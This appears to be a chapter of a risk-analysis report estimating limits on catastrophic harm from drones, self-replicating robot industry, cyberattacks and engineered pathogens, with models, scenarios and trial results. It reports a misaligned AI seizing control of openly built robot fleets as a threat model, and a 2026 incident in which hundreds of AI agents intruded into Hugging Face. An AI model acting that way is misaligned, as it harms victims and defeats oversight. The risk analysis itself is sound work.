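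The United States is trying to build a drone supply chain without Chinese motors and battery packs. Its programme will buy just under 200,000 drones by February 2027, according to Forsal.pl's *Zbudują 7 mln dronów w rok. Ukraina rzuca wyzwanie Amerykanom*. Travis Metz, who runs the programme, says going from zero to 200,000 is much harder than expanding once factories and suppliers are in place. A terrorist group or a rogue AI that had to build its own industry would therefore face the hardest stage first, and would probably attract attention during it.

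Dependence on China helps defenders when the attacker is a buyer, because one government can cut off the supply, but it doesn't limit China itself. The dependence is also shrinking unevenly, and a manufacturer that has replaced most of its imports can still have to stop work if it loses a single part. Nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, and by 2025 the share had fallen to about 38%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's drone innovation reversed Russia's momentum*. But Ukrainian companies supply only 25% of the flight controllers and 14% of the motors for the country's FPV drones, according to Euromaidan Press. *The Drone Supply Chain War* (Amoah, Bazilian and colleagues, 2025) finds Chinese materials or parts in nearly every drone on both sides.

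### Robots that build robots

AI could run the mines and factories that produce magnets and steel. This is the main way limits on materials might weaken, much as AI-run laboratories might weaken the barriers to biological attack. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the consequences of advanced AI, described a version of this process in 2023 as the physical counterpart of a feedback loop in which AI systems design the chips that run more AI systems. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) developed the argument at Forethought in *The industrial explosion*.

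Factories need workers as well as machines. A company with money can build more machines, but as the physicist Damon Binder writes in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, "you cannot manufacture new workers". Robots that could do any physical job would change that, because they could build more robots and the factories, mines and power stations that robots need. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes three phases in which AI systems first direct human workers, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and finally factories assemble products with atomic precision.

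If the stock of robots doubles at a steady pace, then

stock = starting stock × 2^(time ÷ doubling time)

Roughly five million industrial robots are now at work in the world. If that number doubled every year, it would pass one billion, a 200-fold increase, after about 7.6 years. But the number of industrial robots takes several years to double, and most of them are arms fixed to a factory floor, which could not take over general labour. Humanoid robots are much rarer, and manufacturers still make them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering. Even if only 50,000 suitable robots existed at the start, yearly doubling would bring them to one billion in 14.3 years, less than seven years longer than from five million.

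With growth on this scale, current drone output would no longer be reassuring. Ukraine's output has roughly doubled each year since 2023. If it doubled every year from 7 million in 2026, cumulative production would pass 1.6 billion in the eighth year, 2033. Ukraine increased its output by drawing on a much larger Chinese parts industry, and this growth could not continue for long unless that industry grew too. A robot workforce could in principle expand the whole supply chain together, from mines to assembly lines.

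The proportional model also fits general-purpose robots less well than drones, because an FPV drone destroys itself when it attacks, while a robot can act again the next day. The harm a robot army could do depends on the number of robots, the harm each can do per day and the number of days before someone stops them. The size of the army therefore limits how fast it can do harm, but doesn't cap the total. A large stock of robots would also make an AI less dependent on humans for upkeep.

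### How fast the stock could double

Binder (2026), in *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, gives the most detailed estimate of the doubling time. He uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and asks how quickly the economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work. With all output reinvested and every industry growing in step,

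x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry. A gives the inputs that production uses up, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, and K the buildings and equipment that each unit of output requires. The output left after supplying inputs and replacing worn-out equipment becomes new capital, which grows at rate g. Only one value of g lets every industry expand at the same rate, which is the fastest growth the economy can sustain. The doubling time is 0.69 ÷ g.

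Factories, machinery and power stations slow growth more than robots do, because they take much longer to repay what they cost. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and does work worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing power were each ten times as expensive, the economy could still double in just over two years at the current intensity of factory use.

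Binder's main estimate allows for poorer ores, a costlier power system and construction delays. If factories ran as hard as they could in an emergency, the growth rate g would be 0.59 a year, and the economy would double in 1.2 years. Running every plant around the clock would cut the doubling time to nine months. People would consume some of the output, which on his illustrative assumptions lengthens the range of doubling times to between 1.2 and 2.2 years. None of these figures includes new technology apart from the automation of labour.

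Later parts of the series and other researchers give shorter doubling times. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and for the best production method from any period since 1947, and estimates four to eight months. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss a case for doublings every week in the Forethought conversation. The table applies these doubling times to a starting stock of 5 million robots, assuming the number of robots grows at the same rate as the economy.

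| Assumptions | Doubling time | Time from 5 million to 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, emergency intensity, some output consumed | 2.2 years | 17 years |
| Binder, emergency intensity, all output reinvested | 1.2 years | 9 years |
| Binder, plants run nonstop, all output reinvested | 9 months | 6 years |
| *The AI industrial explosion part 3* | 4–8 months | 2.5–5 years |
| Forethought, case for weekly doublings | 1 week | 8 weeks |

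The evidence is weaker for estimates lower in the table. Binder's first estimates rest on existing production methods and the prices companies pay, and he found similar growth rates for other industrial countries, but nobody has built an industry that doubles in a week. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's essay points out that fruit flies can double their biomass in one to three days, and proposes biological robots that would grow similarly. Fruit flies show that fast self-reproduction is physically possible, but they eat food made by other organisms, and their growth doesn't require smelting metal.

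### Objections to the industrial explosion

The argument depends on full automation. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder replies that this amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen, though he concedes the forecast may be right. A forum user commenting on Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder adds that the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible, but show very little about how likely it is. For a ceiling, though, possibility matters more than likelihood. If robots could multiply in this way, today's output does not limit what a later attacker could have.

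*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine objections to the idea that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. The calculated growth rates also apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries. The US economy currently produces too many services and consumer goods and has too little mining and heavy manufacturing, and Binder estimates that changing this mix would take several years. The early doublings would therefore be the slowest, giving defenders more time while there are still few robots.

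Raw materials look like a smaller obstacle than one might expect. A billion robots weighing 70 kilograms each would total 70 million tonnes, about 3% of the iron ore mined in a year. The mines, factories and power stations needed to make and power the robots would require far more material. Copper is the most worrying metal because the average ore grade has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times the present size, copper mines would need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne. The remaining ore would by then be close to the grade below which extraction takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is abundant.

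Oil would run short sooner, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal could replace it, but the large-scale greenhouse gas emissions would themselves be dangerous. Solar and nuclear power avoid that problem but would slow growth. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

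People disagree more about specialised parts than about raw materials. A commenter on Binder's first post suspects that a shortage of advanced chips would limit growth, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Four doublings would take 5 million robots to 80 million. Binder answers that chips are a small part of the capital an economy needs, so extra spending could make up for long delivery times. He admits that he has not studied the industry closely and might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger sector. Another commenter distinguishes the most advanced chips, whose manufacturing equipment is hard to produce quickly, from older designs that many factories could make. Whether chips would limit growth depends on how much computing power a capable robot requires, and Binder's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain has a plausible range of four orders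 of magnitude.

Permits and construction slow growth but don't cap it. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder's main estimate includes an average six-month delay for buildings, and Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* reports his view that the economy could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. A government could refuse permits, but its country would fall behind those that kept building. In Binder's example, two countries start with equal production and can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the production after two years. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states would have an advantage in such a race.

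The strongest reason to expect that defenders could respond in time is that they would see the buildup. Mines, power stations and robot factories are impossible to hide on this scale, and even if the number of robots doubled every four months, it would take two and a half years to grow from 5 million to one billion. This visibility protects people against a secret army, but it does much less if companies and governments build the robots openly for ordinary work and defence, and a misaligned AI or a small group of people only later takes control of them. Nobody would see the growing stock as an attack in progress, and the robots would already exist by the time they were used for one.

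## Cyberattacks and shared software

Each extra drone in an attack needs another motor, battery and explosive charge, but copying a computer program costs almost nothing. If a million computers have the same flaw, one program can disable them all, whatever the attacker's budget. Premise 2, that harm rises no faster than the supply of some input, therefore fails for many cyberattacks. The losses from these attacks may still have a ceiling, but it has to come from the systems under attack.

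### What determines the size of a cyber loss

For an attack on software that many people use,

loss = exposed systems × share vulnerable × cost per system per day × days to recover + physical damage

Exposed systems are the computers an attack could reach, and the share vulnerable is the fraction of them with the flaw. The cost per day covers lost business and the extra work of coping without the computer. Physical damage is the cost of replacing equipment when reinstalling its software doesn't repair it.

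Suppose an attack can reach 100 million computers, 10% of them have the flaw it exploits, each affected computer costs its owner $100 a day while it is down, and repairs take five days. The total loss is $5 billion. If all the computers had the flaw, the same program would cause $50 billion in losses at no extra cost to the attacker.

Most of these factors have a maximum. An attack can't disable more computers than exist, and the output lost while they are down can't exceed what the economy produces. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year, or $300 billion a day. Lasting effects on trade and investment would add to that loss. The number of days has no such maximum, so the formula limits the loss per day, and the total is bounded only if repairs finish.

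The factors also affect one another. When an attack disables ten times as many computers, the same technicians have to repair them all, so each owner waits longer. Daily losses also grow as the wait lengthens. A hospital with a backup generator may lose little on the first day of a blackout but a great deal on the day its fuel runs out. Averages from small incidents will therefore tend to understate the losses from a large one.

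### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

In 2017, the malware NotPetya spread from the servers of a Ukrainian software firm to large companies around the world. Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and the White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, as Fortune (2018) reported. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. Six of the largest known losses, including $870 million at the drug company Merck, total $2.3 billion, so most of the $10 billion is an estimate of what other victims lost. The shipping company Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of computers. It reported $200 million to $300 million in lost revenue and cleanup costs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review*, or thousands of dollars per computer replaced.

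In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed its customers' computers by sending them a faulty update. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The insurance company Parametrix, in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion. Healthcare companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by finance at $1.15 billion and air travel at $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

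These figures imply a loss of at least $635 per affected device, since Parametrix did not count smaller companies. They also imply a total of more than 850 million Windows devices. If the fault had reached all of them at the same average cost, the loss would have been at least $540 billion. That average is probably too high for home computers, because CrowdStrike's customers are mostly organisations, many of which run important services. It may be too low for organisations, which would all have needed technicians at once.

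The number of failed machines can also hide how concentrated the damage is. Fewer than one in a hundred Windows devices failed in the outage, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that it hit three-quarters of the healthcare companies in the Fortune 500.

### Attempts to state a worst case

"A Worst-Case Worm" (2004), by Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson of the International Computer Science Institute, estimates that the most damaging plausible computer worm would cause roughly $50 billion in damage, counting only the United States. That is equivalent to 50 million computers at $1,000 each. The paper assumes the worm would attack common Windows services, which makes the number of exposed systems very large. Weaver and Paxson wanted to help society judge how seriously to take the threat and how much to invest against it, according to Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at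 $50 Billion*.

The insurance market Lloyd's of London has since published several larger scenarios. Fortune (2017) describes one in which an attack hits cloud services, the rented computing that many companies run on. *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds* (Lloyd's) describes another, in which contagious malware spreads through many organisations.

*Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015), a joint study with the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes Lloyd's best-known scenario, in which an attack damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States. The grid becomes unstable, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC lose power. Power returns to about half the area within three days, but restoring it to 90% takes two weeks.

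With 50 damaged generators, the cost to the US economy over five years is $243 billion. It rises to $544 billion if recovery takes three weeks, and passes $1 trillion with 100 damaged generators and a four-week recovery. Lloyd's equates the three outages to 3.8, 8.1 and 13.8 days with the whole region dark. The cost per dark day stays between $64 billion and $74 billion, so the length of the blackout explains most of the difference between the three totals. Each dark day costs about four times what the region produces in a day, because Lloyd's includes lasting economic effects.

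The largest scenario, also developed by Lloyd's (2023) with the Cambridge centre, is an attack on a major financial payments system. Such a system may run on relatively few computers, but each day of an outage has an enormous cost because businesses can't pay one another even if their own computers work. The average global loss over five years, weighted by the probability of each version, is $3.5 trillion. The estimated global loss from a pandemic scenario in the same series is $13.6 trillion.

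| Event | What the victims share | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Business software and connected networks | $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | One security product | At least $5.4 billion |
| Weaver and Paxson's worm | Windows services | $50 billion |
| Cloud scenario in Fortune | A cloud provider | $53 billion on average, up to $121 billion |
| Lloyd's ransomware scenario | Contagious malware | Almost $200 billion |
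| Lloyd's blackout scenario | A regional power grid | $243 billion to $1 trillion over five years |
| Lloyd's payments scenario | A payments system | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion over five years |

NotPetya cost a fifth as much as Weaver and Paxson's hypothetical worm and less than a thousandth of the most extreme payments scenario, so no actual attack has tested the larger estimates. None of these figures is a ceiling. Lloyd's chose events severe enough to test insurers, and a less likely event could cost more.

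The probabilities are also uncertain. Lloyd's gives the mildest payments attack a 3.32% chance over five years, but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event, which would make the five-year chance about 16%. Lloyd's puts the chance of the most extreme version at 0.12%. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* notes that British government research also found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely.

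### Why cyberattacks have not caused mass deaths

These estimates are of financial losses, which can be large without many deaths. Several protections usually give people time to restore a service or find a substitute before its absence becomes fatal.

Organisations run different equipment and different versions of the same software, so a single attack rarely works everywhere. In Lloyd's blackout scenario, only 10% of generators are vulnerable, or 20% in the most severe version. But a power grid can collapse long before every generator fails. Lee, Moskowitz and Pinelis (2018), in *Quantifying Improbability*, tested the scenario at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. In that scenario, attackers need to remove only about 10% of the region's generating capacity to start the blackout.

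Lee and colleagues agreed with Lloyd's that the attack was possible but improbable. They found that it became considerably more probable if the attackers had slightly more skill or accepted more risk. Small improvements in defence also had a large effect, and even imperfect defences could make success very unlikely. Several of their assumptions favoured the attackers. For example, they ignored the risk of detection. These results describe a bottleneck because skill, risk tolerance and defence affect the chance of a blackout but not its size.

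When computers fail, staff can often go back to working by hand. FedEx's courier business TNT Express did this after NotPetya, though Cyber Security Hub's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Costs Maersk At Least $200M* reports widespread delays a month later. Stockpiles also help. After NotPetya stopped production at Merck, the company borrowed HPV vaccine from the US emergency stockpile, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But a company that stops practising manual work will eventually have nobody who knows how to do it, and stockpiles can run out.

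Software is also easy to restore if its owner has a clean copy, because the easy copying that spreads an attack also helps with the repair. Equipment takes longer to replace, but it is hard to destroy with malware because generators and other machines have protective devices. In the Lloyd's scenario, these devices prevent damage at 57% of the control rooms that the attackers enter.

Blackouts with other causes have generally been either widespread or long. In 2003, a technical failure and poor coordination cut power to 56 million people in Italy for 18 hours. A blackout in the United States and Canada that year affected 50 million people and lasted four days. A 1998 blackout in New Zealand lasted four weeks but affected only 70,000 people. After the widespread failures, operators mainly had to restart equipment that still worked. A cyberattack that destroyed equipment across a region could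 cause a blackout as widespread as Italy's and as long as New Zealand's.

### Long blackouts

Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, would be among the hardest equipment to replace. Utilities order them individually, they can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and in recent years delivery has often taken two to four years. Suppose an attack destroyed D transformers and factories could supply R replacements a year. The last replacement would arrive after D ÷ R years, and the total service lost, in transformer-years, would be

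D × (D ÷ R) ÷ 2 = D² ÷ 2R

If factories supplied 50 replacement transformers a year, utilities that lost 100 would wait an average of one year for each, which adds up to 100 transformer-years of lost service. If they lost 1,000, the average wait would be ten years and the total would be 10,000 transformer-years. The total grows a hundredfold when losses grow tenfold because all the utilities would be waiting for the same factories. In practice, lost service would grow more slowly, because utilities would share spares and reroute power, and manufacturers would expand production. There is also no public record of malware destroying large transformers in such numbers.

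A long blackout would kill people mainly by disrupting services that depend on electricity. In the Lloyd's scenario, water pumps stop and sewage contaminates the supply of 2 million people. A chemical leak into another water supply sends 10,000 people for treatment. Fuel stations close, card payments fail, and some hospitals lose their backup generators. Heat kills residents of nursing homes. Food and medicine run short because suppliers need refrigeration, transport and a way to take payment. Repairs become harder because engineers need fuel and working telephones.

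Puerto Rico gives some idea of the death rate from a long blackout. Hurricane Maria wrecked the island's grid in September 2017, and restoring power to everyone took about eleven months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the storm and its aftermath caused 2,975 excess deaths through February 2018, about 0.09% of the population. The same rate worldwide would mean about 7 million deaths, less than 1% of the threshold for a global catastrophe. However, Puerto Rico received food, fuel and engineers from elsewhere. If every country lost power together, none could send much help, and the death rate could be far higher.

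In a much more alarming estimate, William Graham and Peter Vincent Pry, who had worked on a US congressional commission on electromagnetic pulse, told Congress in 2017 that a nuclear explosion high above the country could shut down the grid indefinitely and kill up to 90% of Americans within a year. They were describing a nuclear weapon rather than a cyberattack, and their estimate is largely a judgement about hunger and disorder, because no modern country has spent a year without electricity. Even 90% of Americans would be about 300 million people, well short of 800 million.

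No cyberattack in these analyses causes a global catastrophe on its own. Even if all 93 million people in the Lloyd's blackout died, the toll would be under 12% of the threshold of 800 million deaths. A scenario in the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Integrated Infrastructure Cyber Resiliency in Society* (2020) affects 9 million to 13 million electricity customers in Britain. To reach the threshold, an attack would probably have to keep the power off for months on several continents, whose grids use different equipment and are mostly unconnected.

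This makes a global catastrophe look very difficult, but the lack of a published estimate is only weak evidence that one is impossible, because researchers have the least evidence about the worst cases. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Counting the cost* found that people generally cope well with short blackouts and that no recent one had caused considerable social unrest. It warned that a nationwide outage of more than 48 hours could have a severe impact, but described this as so unlikely in Britain that nobody could model the effects.

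### What AI changed in 2026

Differences between computer networks protect them partly because an attacker must spend expert time studying each one. AI could make that study take far less expert time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures progress on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete, according to AISI. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

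AISI reports that by May, a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. But neither simulation had active defenders, and *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes AISI's warning that the results don't show how the models would perform against defended companies.

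AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no planted route to success. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI expected every model released in 2026 to fail. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time as 15.4 hours and the median cost as $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt.

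At $168 each, attacks on 10,000 different networks would cost about $1.7 million. They would use about 730 billion tokens, or 4% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's models generated in a day in late 2025. The networks would not need to share a flaw, because the model could look for a different one in each. The number of victims would then rise in proportion to the computing power used, as premise 2 requires, but computing power would be so cheap that this would offer little protection.

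Real networks may be harder targets. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and no human defenders were watching the range. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But the NCSC also thinks many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy, and AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

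A large loss requires more than breaking into a network. The results in Zero Energy are evidence that more networks are vulnerable, but the task was to gain administrative control of part of the network, so they don't show how much damage a model could do or how long the victim would need to recover. They leave the other factors in the formula largely unresolved.

In July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a real intrusion into Hugging Face over three days, according to METR's investigation. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible. The agents attacked only one company, and damage was not their main aim, so the incident is better evidence about scale and slow detection than about how much damage such a group could do if it tried.

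The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, were down for days after an AI-powered attack.

Defenders can use the same technology. A software company can have a model search its product for flaws and fix them before an attacker finds them. Shared software then helps defenders, because one repair can protect every customer. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to make sure they can isolate and restore damaged systems while critical services keep running. The first measure reduces the share vulnerable,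 and the second reduces both the cost per day and the days to recover.

A repair protects only the computers that receive it. Many hospitals and factories have old equipment that they can't easily update, and the NCSC recommends taking such systems offline if their owners can't monitor or patch them effectively. Faster updates also carry a risk. The CrowdStrike outage began with a security update that reached millions of machines before anyone caught the error. A company can send each update to a few customers first, but the others remain vulnerable longer.

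## Laboratory work as a barrier to biological attack

A pathogen that passes from person to person can spread without further work by the attacker, much as a computer worm does. But producing it first takes laboratory work that can fail at many points. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on this difficulty when they argue that biological attacks still face a physical barrier.

Laboratory work is a bottleneck for biological attacks. Once a pathogen that spreads between people is released, the death toll depends on the pathogen and on how people respond, not on the attacker's laboratory. If the weapon doesn't spread between people, the attacker must make a dose for each victim, so harm rises with production, as it does with drones, and a small laboratory can do only limited damage.

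### How the stages multiply

The chance of success in Anterola and colleagues' formula is itself a product. For an attack with n stages, it is

P = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing one stage for an attacker who has completed all the earlier ones. With five stages at 30% each, P is 0.24%, or about one attempt in 400. If AI raises two of the stages to 80%, P rises to about 1.7%, seven times as much. Perfect help with those two stages would still leave it at 2.7%, because the other three would be as hard as before. Moderate help with everything would achieve more: raising all five stages from 30% to 60% gives 7.8%.

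Multiplying average success rates underestimates how many attackers complete every stage if the same people tend to succeed each time. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled and has an 80% chance of passing each of five stages, while the others have a 24% chance. The average at each stage is still about 30%, but more than 3% of attackers, nearly all of them skilled, get through all five. That is about 14 times the share found by multiplying the averages.

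More attempts also raise the chance that at least one succeeds, and one success may be enough to cause large-scale harm if the pathogen spreads widely. If 100 people try independently and each has a 0.24% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 22%. If each has a 1.7% chance, it is more than 80%. An attacker can also repeat a failed stage, so a 30% chance per try becomes 66% over three independent tries.

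### The barriers for a lone attacker

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, describes three technical barriers that "lone wolves" would have to overcome. The term covers individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. They have to identify a pathogen that could cause an epidemic, which is difficult even for experts. They need the laboratory skills to produce it. They also have to obtain materials and work for months without attracting police attention. Righetti rates the first two barriers as hard and the third as medium, but describes the evidence on the first two as limited.

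Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single barrier stops every attempt. They compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Removing one barrier matters less if the others are strong, but removing several multiplies the effect.

The report combines these barriers in a model with six factors:

expected deaths per year = people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

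The first five factors determine how often a deliberate epidemic happens, and the last is the number of deaths per epidemic. In the scenario where AI coaches attackers in laboratory work and planning, Righetti raises the laboratory success rate and the share who try, but leaves deaths per epidemic unchanged. An AI that helped to find a more dangerous pathogen could raise deaths per epidemic too. In a September 2026 New York Times analysis reported by the Greek site enikos.gr, the Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy says today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk, but he thinks this could change as models built for biological research develop.

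Most research on AI and laboratory skills concerns novices because there are so many of them. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people in the world have both a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money for an attempt, compared with about 20 million who have science or engineering degrees. If AI taught the laboratory work to an extra 10% of those 20 million, two million more people could do it. Very few of them would want to kill anyone, but with so many people, even a tiny share could make some attempts.

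Most would-be attackers also give up early. Righetti estimates, from studies of past plots and a survey of forecasters, that 32% of those willing to work on a biological weapon for one month would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. An AI that helps only the most persistent therefore adds few successful attackers. To add many, it would have to make the work quick enough for people who would otherwise stop after a few months to finish.

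### Why attacks have been rare

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, in 2001. Biosecurity practitioners with decades of laboratory experience told Olvera that such attacks are rare mainly because biological weapons are hard to make and work badly as weapons. An attacker can't time or aim a virus, and vaccinating one's own side beforehand would give the plan away. For almost any practical goal, a bomb or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI also helps with bombings and cyberattacks, so it doesn't yet give attackers much reason to switch to biological weapons.

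Most attackers avoid contagious pathogens because nobody can control how far they spread. That deters a group least if it wants an uncontrolled epidemic, and it also makes the harm hard to limit. The historical record is too short to rule out a yearly risk of 1%, since at that rate the world would still have a 64% chance of going 45 years without a deliberate epidemic.

Experts disagree widely about how many people could carry out such an attack today. Olvera reports two estimates for the United States. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimates that 6,000 to 10,000 of about 100,000 academic biologists are capable, not counting people in industry. Michael Montague's estimate is 40 to 70 people, from a starting pool of 400,000 to 700,000. He assumes that one in ten has the knowledge for a difficult late stage, that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred could work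 there unsupervised for long enough.

Montague's chain model treats the three conditions as independent. People with specialised knowledge are more likely to work in laboratories with specialised equipment, so multiplying the three fractions may give too low a figure. Sharkey and Montague also disagree about the facts, especially how difficult the late stage is and whether colleagues would notice someone using the laboratory at night.

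### Can AI teach tacit knowledge?

Even someone with complete written instructions may lack the practical skill, or tacit knowledge, to follow them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, according to Righetti. It failed several times to make biological weapons and then turned to a chemical one. People who consider tacit knowledge a strong barrier expect AI to make little difference, because a chatbot supplies text, and a lack of text wasn't the cult's main problem.

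*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, published by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in October 2026) argues that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Some of it is expert judgement that people could write down but usually haven't. Some is muscle memory, and some exists only in the shared habits of a team. AI can most easily supply the unwritten judgement. It can't practise on a person's behalf, though Righetti imagines future systems that watch users through a camera and correct their technique as they work.

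Jia and colleagues rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years. Basic competence is common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year, including teenagers, enter an international competition in biological engineering.

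Those students had teachers and could ask for help openly, which a secret attacker can't do. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a barrier but argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The dispute is therefore partly about which skills an attack requires, and a list of how long each skill takes to learn can't settle that.

### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI can teach these skills comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block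 dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

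The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gain was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

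In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). An increase of that size at each of three stages would almost triple the overall chance of success, but the model's estimate for completing all three core tasks was much lower, at 1.32 times (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

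So few participants completed all three tasks that the main comparison was weak. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing all three tasks comes from multiplying the chances for each, so it falls well below the rate for any single task, and one or two lucky participants can change the result. With completion this rare, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

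### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The trial alone can't show why AI helped so little. The participants may have lacked practical skill, or the models may have given them bad advice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that demonstrations teach manual skills better than text does. But the models also made serious mistakes on one core task, and users had trouble spotting them.

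*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined that task using chat transcripts and participants' laboratory notebooks. Before the practical work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the practical work seemed to be the main problem.

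The notebooks showed that many people had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and all 12 successes came from that group. Their success rate in the practical work was therefore as high as 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task.

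That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at the practical work. But planning errors clearly caused some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these errors and cope better with poorly written questions. They expect that a trial with newer models could show a larger benefit.

### What a null result with older models can show

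The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices competent within eight weeks. One of the trial's organisers reports that the result surprised most specialists and forecasters, and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk (METR, 2026). OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, so the trial showed that a model can score highly on written questions and still give beginners little practical help.

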